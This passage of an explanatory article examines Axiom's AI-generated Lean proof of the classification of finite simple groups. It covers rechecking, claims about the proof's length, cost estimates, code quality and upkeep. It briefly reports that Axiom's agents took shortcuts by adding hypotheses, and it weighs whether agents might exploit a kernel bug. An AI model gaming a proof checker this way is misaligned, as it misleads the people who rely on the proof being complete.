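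Axiom's proof probably drew less attention than the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis for ordinary reasons. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, and the Lean code was its only proof, so dozens of people compiled it within a day. Mathematicians had already relied on a paper proof of the classification for decades. Axiom's code is also two and a half times as long as the Riemann code and uses more libraries, and Mathlib has no statement of the classification to compare with Axiom's.

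Axiom's agents are very unlikely to have exploited a kernel bug. Axiom began work two months after Lean's developers fixed the July bug. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger that bug; an agent would have had to write a special program that passed a malformed definition straight to the kernel, and that program would be visible in the source. Breitner had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had asked it to. The recorded shortcuts by Axiom's agents were added hypotheses, which don't require a kernel bug.

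The recheck is still worth running because a second kernel would find an invalid step even if nobody suspected one. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture drew suspicion at once because the result was so surprising, whereas an invalid step in the formal proof of the classification would lead to the conclusion everyone expected, so nobody would have a reason to look for it. Axiom could encourage a recheck most simply by publishing an export, which would let volunteers skip compilation, the most demanding step.

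| Check | Question it answers | Status for the classification, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compile in isolation | Is the published code complete and consistent? | Done by Axiom; no outside build of the whole found |
| Axiom audit | Is any proof missing, or any assumption added? | Axiom states no `sorry` and only the three standard axioms; no outside audit found |
| Comparator | Is the proved theorem the same as in a separate copy of the statement? | No run found |
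| Independent kernel | Does the proof hold up if the official kernel has a bug? | No run found |

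## Size, cost and later use of the code

Axiom's code is so large that rechecking it takes a lot of computation, and the company also promotes the theorem mainly for its size. In the subtitle of its announcement, Axiom calls the classification "the longest proof in the history of mathematics". Later in the announcement, it claims more narrowly that the original proof is widely considered the longest that humans have written.

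The narrower claim is old and probably right. In December 1985, Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* put the proof at 15,000 pages and called it unprecedented. Elwes (2006), in *An enormous theorem*, counted over 10,000 pages and concluded that it must be the longest in history. The exact length depends on the version, since the original papers overlap and contain detours. nLab, a mathematics wiki, estimates the second-generation proof at 5,000 pages. Even that would be about ten times as long as the famously long proof of the Robertson–Seymour theorem on graphs.

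The claim is false without the words "by humans". In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to study Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$. They showed that one can colour the numbers from 1 to $n$ red or blue so that no triple has a single colour for $n=7{,}824$, but not for $n=7{,}825$. To prove the second part, the computer split the possible colourings into about a million cases and recorded the steps that rule out each one, producing a 200-terabyte proof. Heule later produced a two-petabyte proof for a similar problem.

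If a line of Axiom's code averages 50 characters, the 43.1 million lines come to about 2 gigabytes, so the proof about triples is roughly 100,000 times as large. That proof consists of a vast number of tiny logical steps of the same few types, none of them meant to be cited individually, whereas Axiom's code has 2.05 million named definitions and theorems.

Axiom's proof is the longest known public Lean proof of a single theorem. 虎嗅网 also calls it the first Lean code base above 40 million lines and the largest open-source project ever, ahead of the Linux kernel. Both claims are doubtful. De Moura had already mentioned a Lean repository of more than 50 million lines that October. Linux passed 40 million lines in early 2025 and was growing by about two million a year, so the two projects are too close in size to rank without a common way of counting lines.

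### Lines, pages and declarations

Several other large Lean proofs appeared within about three months of Axiom's. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) follows a book of about 520 pages by John Morgan and Gang Tian. Grigori Perelman first proved the conjecture, which characterizes the three-dimensional sphere, in 2002–2003.

| Project | Pages of the written source | Lines of Lean | Lines per page | Time |
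|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 15,000 | 43.1 million | 2,900 | 24 days |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 | 13 million | 100,000 | 11 days |
| Poincaré conjecture | 520 | 3.2 million | 6,200 | just over two weeks, after months of preparation |
| Stacks Project | 7,500 | 16 million | 2,100 | no figure found |
| Riemann hypothesis, first version | none | 17.4 million | – | months |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact version | none | 76,000 | – | posted five days later |

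The figure for Fermat's Last Theorem is so high because Andrew Wiles's 129 pages cite a large body of earlier mathematics, which Claude also had to formalize. The Stacks Project is a better comparison for the classification because it develops its subject from the foundations, and the classification's 15,000 pages likewise contain most of the specialized theory they use. The two formalizations have similar numbers of lines per page.

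Axiom's code averages 21 lines per declaration. The version of the Fermat proof that Anthropic describes averages 23 lines across its 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, and Mathlib averages about nine lines per declaration. These averages are approximate because projects count declarations differently. Lean generates some auxiliary declarations automatically, as mentioned in the notes to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of that proof's files. If Axiom's total includes such declarations, the ones its agents wrote average more than 21 lines.

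Line counts are also inconsistent between projects. About 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof are software-generated boilerplate. About 7% of the remaining lines come from early attempts that Anthropic describes as failures. The Poincaré total excludes comments.

A proof's line count may be a poor guide to the length of its argument, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. Five days after Alpöge released his proof, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves the same five statements in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant for readers. The original is almost 230 times as long as the compact edition. Rubinstein compiled the compact edition and checked it with six kernels, all of which accepted it.

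### What the project may have cost

Axiom has not published the project's cost. According to 机器之心, it also has not named the models its agents used, so outsiders cannot work out the cost from list prices.

Two other projects allow a rough guess at the tokens and money Axiom used. The Fermat proof took about six billion output tokens, or some 460 per line. At that rate, Axiom's 43.1 million lines would have taken about 20 billion. Zhang and colleagues spent about $25,000 on AI subscriptions and rented servers for 3.2 million lines, which would be about $340,000 at Axiom's scale. Both calculations assume that a line of group theory takes as much work as a line of number theory or geometry. Subscriptions are usually cheaper for heavy users than paying by the token, so Axiom's bill could have been several times higher.

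Neither figure includes salaries. If all 31 contributors had worked on the classification every day for 24 days, the total would be about two person-years. By comparison, Gonthier's team needed more than six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, whose original proof has 255 pages. At that pace, 15,000 pages would take about 350 years.

### Tracing what a result depends on

A mathematician who cites the classification in a paper relies indirectly on hundreds of articles. In Lean, every proof term contains the names of the theorems it uses, so a program can follow those names to list everything a result depends on. Axiom published an interactive map of these dependencies with the code.

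Someone who needs only the Gorenstein–Walter theorem on groups with dihedral Sylow 2-subgroups can check whether Axiom's proof of it relies on Walter's later work or on the quasithin case. They can also delete one of the theorem's hypotheses and recompile. If the proof still compiles, the hypothesis was unnecessary; otherwise, Lean reports where the proof fails, which is often where the hypothesis was needed.

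The map shows what one particular proof of a theorem uses, and the theorem may not need all of it. For example, the proof of the headline statement uses "Preservation of simple tops", but a shorter route avoids it.

### Using the classification in other proofs

Group theorists often prove a statement about finite groups by reducing it to simple groups and then checking the groups listed in the classification. Otto Schreier's conjecture, for example, is that the outer automorphism group of every finite simple group is solvable, and every known proof uses the classification. An *automorphism* of a group is a rearrangement of its elements that respects multiplication, an *inner* automorphism is conjugation by a fixed element, and the *outer automorphism group* is the group of all automorphisms divided by the inner ones.

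The proof goes through the list of finite simple groups case by case. The outer automorphism group of $A_n$ has order 2, except for $A_6$, where it has order 4. For a sporadic group, the order is 1 or 2. The groups of Lie type take longer, but their outer automorphisms come from a few standard sources, such as the automorphisms of the finite field, and these generate solvable groups.

Before Axiom's release, a formal proof that relied on the classification had to assume it. Such a proof can now use Axiom's proof instead, as long as both use the same statement of the classification, including the same definitions of the groups. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, an experimental collection of research papers formalized by AI, lists the "megatheorems" its papers cite, with a warning that people still need to check how these theorems are formulated.

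Axiom's theorem states that every finite simple group is isomorphic to a group on the list. Most applications also need facts about these groups, such as their orders, maximal subgroups or matrix representations. Proving Schreier's conjecture, for example, requires the outer automorphism group of each group on the list. Anyone formalizing such an application in Lean would have to find out which of the necessary facts Axiom's agents have already proved, and prove the rest.

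Someone writing a proof that uses the classification can assume the theorem while they work and avoid compiling 43.1 million lines. The full code is needed only at the end, to show that the finished proof has no unproved assumptions. Smaller parts of the project are useful as they are. Popov and Rastelli and Guu built on its definition of the Monster within weeks.

### Finding a shorter proof

The simplest way to shorten a formal proof is to delete everything the main theorem does not depend on. Zhang and colleagues cut their code from 3.2 to 2.8 million lines this way. The next steps are to merge lemmas that state the same fact and replace long arguments with shorter ones. Agents can rewrite the proof extensively because the theorem's statement stays fixed and the kernel checks each new version.

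Axiom's code is very unlikely to shrink by the same factor as the Riemann proof, because that would leave about 190,000 lines, or fewer than 13 for each page of the original papers. Gonthier's proof, which people wrote with great care, has about 40,000 lines specific to the Feit–Thompson theorem, or roughly 160 for each page of the 1963 paper. At that density, 15,000 pages would need about 2.4 million lines and a 5,000-page proof about 800,000. These estimates are crude, since Lean and Rocq differ and Gonthier's team worked mainly from later books. But they suggest that a careful rewrite could be less than a tenth as long as Axiom's code and still run to more than a million lines.

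### Duplication and hidden lemmas

A library is easy to build on if each fact appears once, under a name that others can find. Agents working on separate tasks tend to write facts into the middle of a proof instead:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem conj_involution {G : Type*} [Group G] (g t : G)
    (h : t * t = 1) : (g * t * g⁻¹) * (g * t * g⁻¹) = 1 := by
  have key : (g * t * g⁻¹) * (g * t * g⁻¹) = g * (t * t) * g⁻¹ := by
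    group
  rw [key, h, mul_one, mul_inv_cancel]
```

The theorem is that if $t$ squares to the identity, so does any conjugate of $t$. The intermediate fact `key` holds for every $t$ and would be useful elsewhere, but it exists only inside this proof, so an agent that needs it for another theorem has to prove it again. Mathlib already has a more general version, `conj_mul`, and a human reviewer would probably ask the author to use that.

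*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) measured how common such habits are in four AI-generated libraries and two human-written ones, with Mathlib as the standard. It left out Axiom's classification because building and analysing it takes a lot of computing, so most of the 43.1 million lines have no comparable measurements. It did cover Tau Ceti, the source of the headline statement and the definitions of the simple groups. It also covered Mathlib's collection of one-off proofs, which people write and review but do not intend as a foundation for other work.

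| Measure | Mathlib | Mathlib's one-off proofs | Tau Ceti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts like `key` per theorem | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Theorems with at least one such fact | 10% | 31% | 30% |
| Private declarations | 1.1% | 3.3% | 14.0% |
| Instances | 10.7% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23% | 19% | 44% |

On the first two measures, Tau Ceti is almost the same as the one-off proofs that people write. Facts may therefore end up buried inside proofs partly because the code is aimed at a particular theorem, whoever writes it. Axiom's classification also has a single goal, so it probably contains many buried facts.

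The other differences are harder to explain that way. People's one-off proofs are much closer to Mathlib than Tau Ceti is in their use of private declarations, instances and explicit arguments, all of which affect how easily someone else can use the code. Other files can't use a *private* declaration. An *instance* tells Lean that an object has a certain structure, for example that a set of matrices forms a group. Lean can then apply general theorems about groups to it automatically. An *explicit argument* is one that the user has to supply by hand.

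The census does not measure duplication directly. Asher and Pellegrino also did not control for subject, and they have not yet tested whether their statistics improve when someone cleans up a library. The percentages should therefore not be read as quality scores. They are only indirect evidence about the classification code, and a sample of Axiom's own files would be more informative.

### Upkeep and Mathlib's standards

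Lean and Mathlib change often, and a proof written for one version may fail to compile with the next. Axiom warns that another of its repositories, *Agree to Disagree*, is not guaranteed to be compatible with any version except Lean 4.28.0. If an update broke one in a thousand of the declarations in the classification code, someone would have to repair about 2,000 of them, along with any others that failed as a result.

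This does not invalidate the proof, because anyone can still check the old code with the old version of Lean. But using two libraries together normally requires versions of both that work with the same versions of Lean and Mathlib. The six libraries in the census used three different versions of Lean. In FormalFrontier, a collection of 44 AI-generated libraries, one library depended on a different version of Mathlib from the rest, and ten did not build completely. AI agents can do many of the repairs, but someone has to pay for the repairs after every update.

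Moving the code into Mathlib would solve much of this problem, because Mathlib's maintainers keep it up to date. But people review every contribution to Mathlib, which has grown to about 2.4 million lines since 2017. At that average rate, accepting 43.1 million lines would take more than 160 years. According to Anthropic, the Fermat proof was not in a form Mathlib would accept either.

Axiom Math divided its Stacks Project code into two parts. `StacksFrontier` contains what the agents wrote. People can claim a piece of it, check it against the textbook, improve it and move it into `StacksCore`, which follows Mathlib's standards. The aim is to contribute as much of this to Mathlib as is reasonable. The same arrangement would suit the classification if people started with the definitions of the groups and the most cited theorems, and left the long case arguments as they are.

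Axiom Math describes the Stacks Project as a library for reuse and the classification as organized around a single theorem. It calls the Stacks code, at 16 million lines, the largest integrated, reusable library of formalized mathematics. The classification code is more than twice as long, so the company evidently does not count it as that kind of library.

### Certainty and understanding

虎嗅网 reports that Ken Ono, one of the project's mathematicians, was in tears when the proof was finished. His late father, also a mathematician, had introduced him to leading group theorists when he was a child. Most of the public argument about the value of such proofs has been about Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis.

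Buzzard welcomed the Fermat proof. He told Anthropic that AI formalizations had become robust enough to build on, and that the same techniques would help find errors in the literature, reduce the work of referees and check mathematics that language models write. Axiom's formalization supports his point about errors, since its agents took only weeks to find the false step in Walter's paper that readers had missed for forty years.

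Others stress how much a formal proof leaves unexplained. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected that proof to stand but wrote that "mathematicians of course won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean". He thought distilling the ideas would take years. Alpöge largely agrees. He considers it routine to turn the code into "a huge, unreadable document" and describes the proof as just a step. He intends to understand the argument next and then write it up properly.

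That objection has less force for the classification because people had already written a proof, and a few of them understood large parts of it. The subject lacked a complete check of the proof. Elwes recalls that many mathematicians were sceptical when Gorenstein first considered the proof finished in 1981. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* treats the classification as a case study in the role of trust and consensus in mathematics. Most people who used the theorem had to trust the specialists, and a formal proof gives them a reason to believe it that does not depend on the specialists' memory or reputation.

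Readers will learn little from the code about why there are exactly 26 sporadic groups. The code follows the first-generation proof, which specialists have spent more than forty years trying to replace with a clearer one. A dependency map can show that one lemma is used to prove another, but not which of the 2.05 million declarations contain the main ideas.

Turning a formal proof into an explanation is hard even with AI. Within two days of the Riemann announcement, Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide to the argument. The guide reduces the proof's central inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but does not fully prove any of them. From its October release on the classification, Axiom wrote up only the Unbalanced Group Theorem as a conventional paper, in 35 pages.
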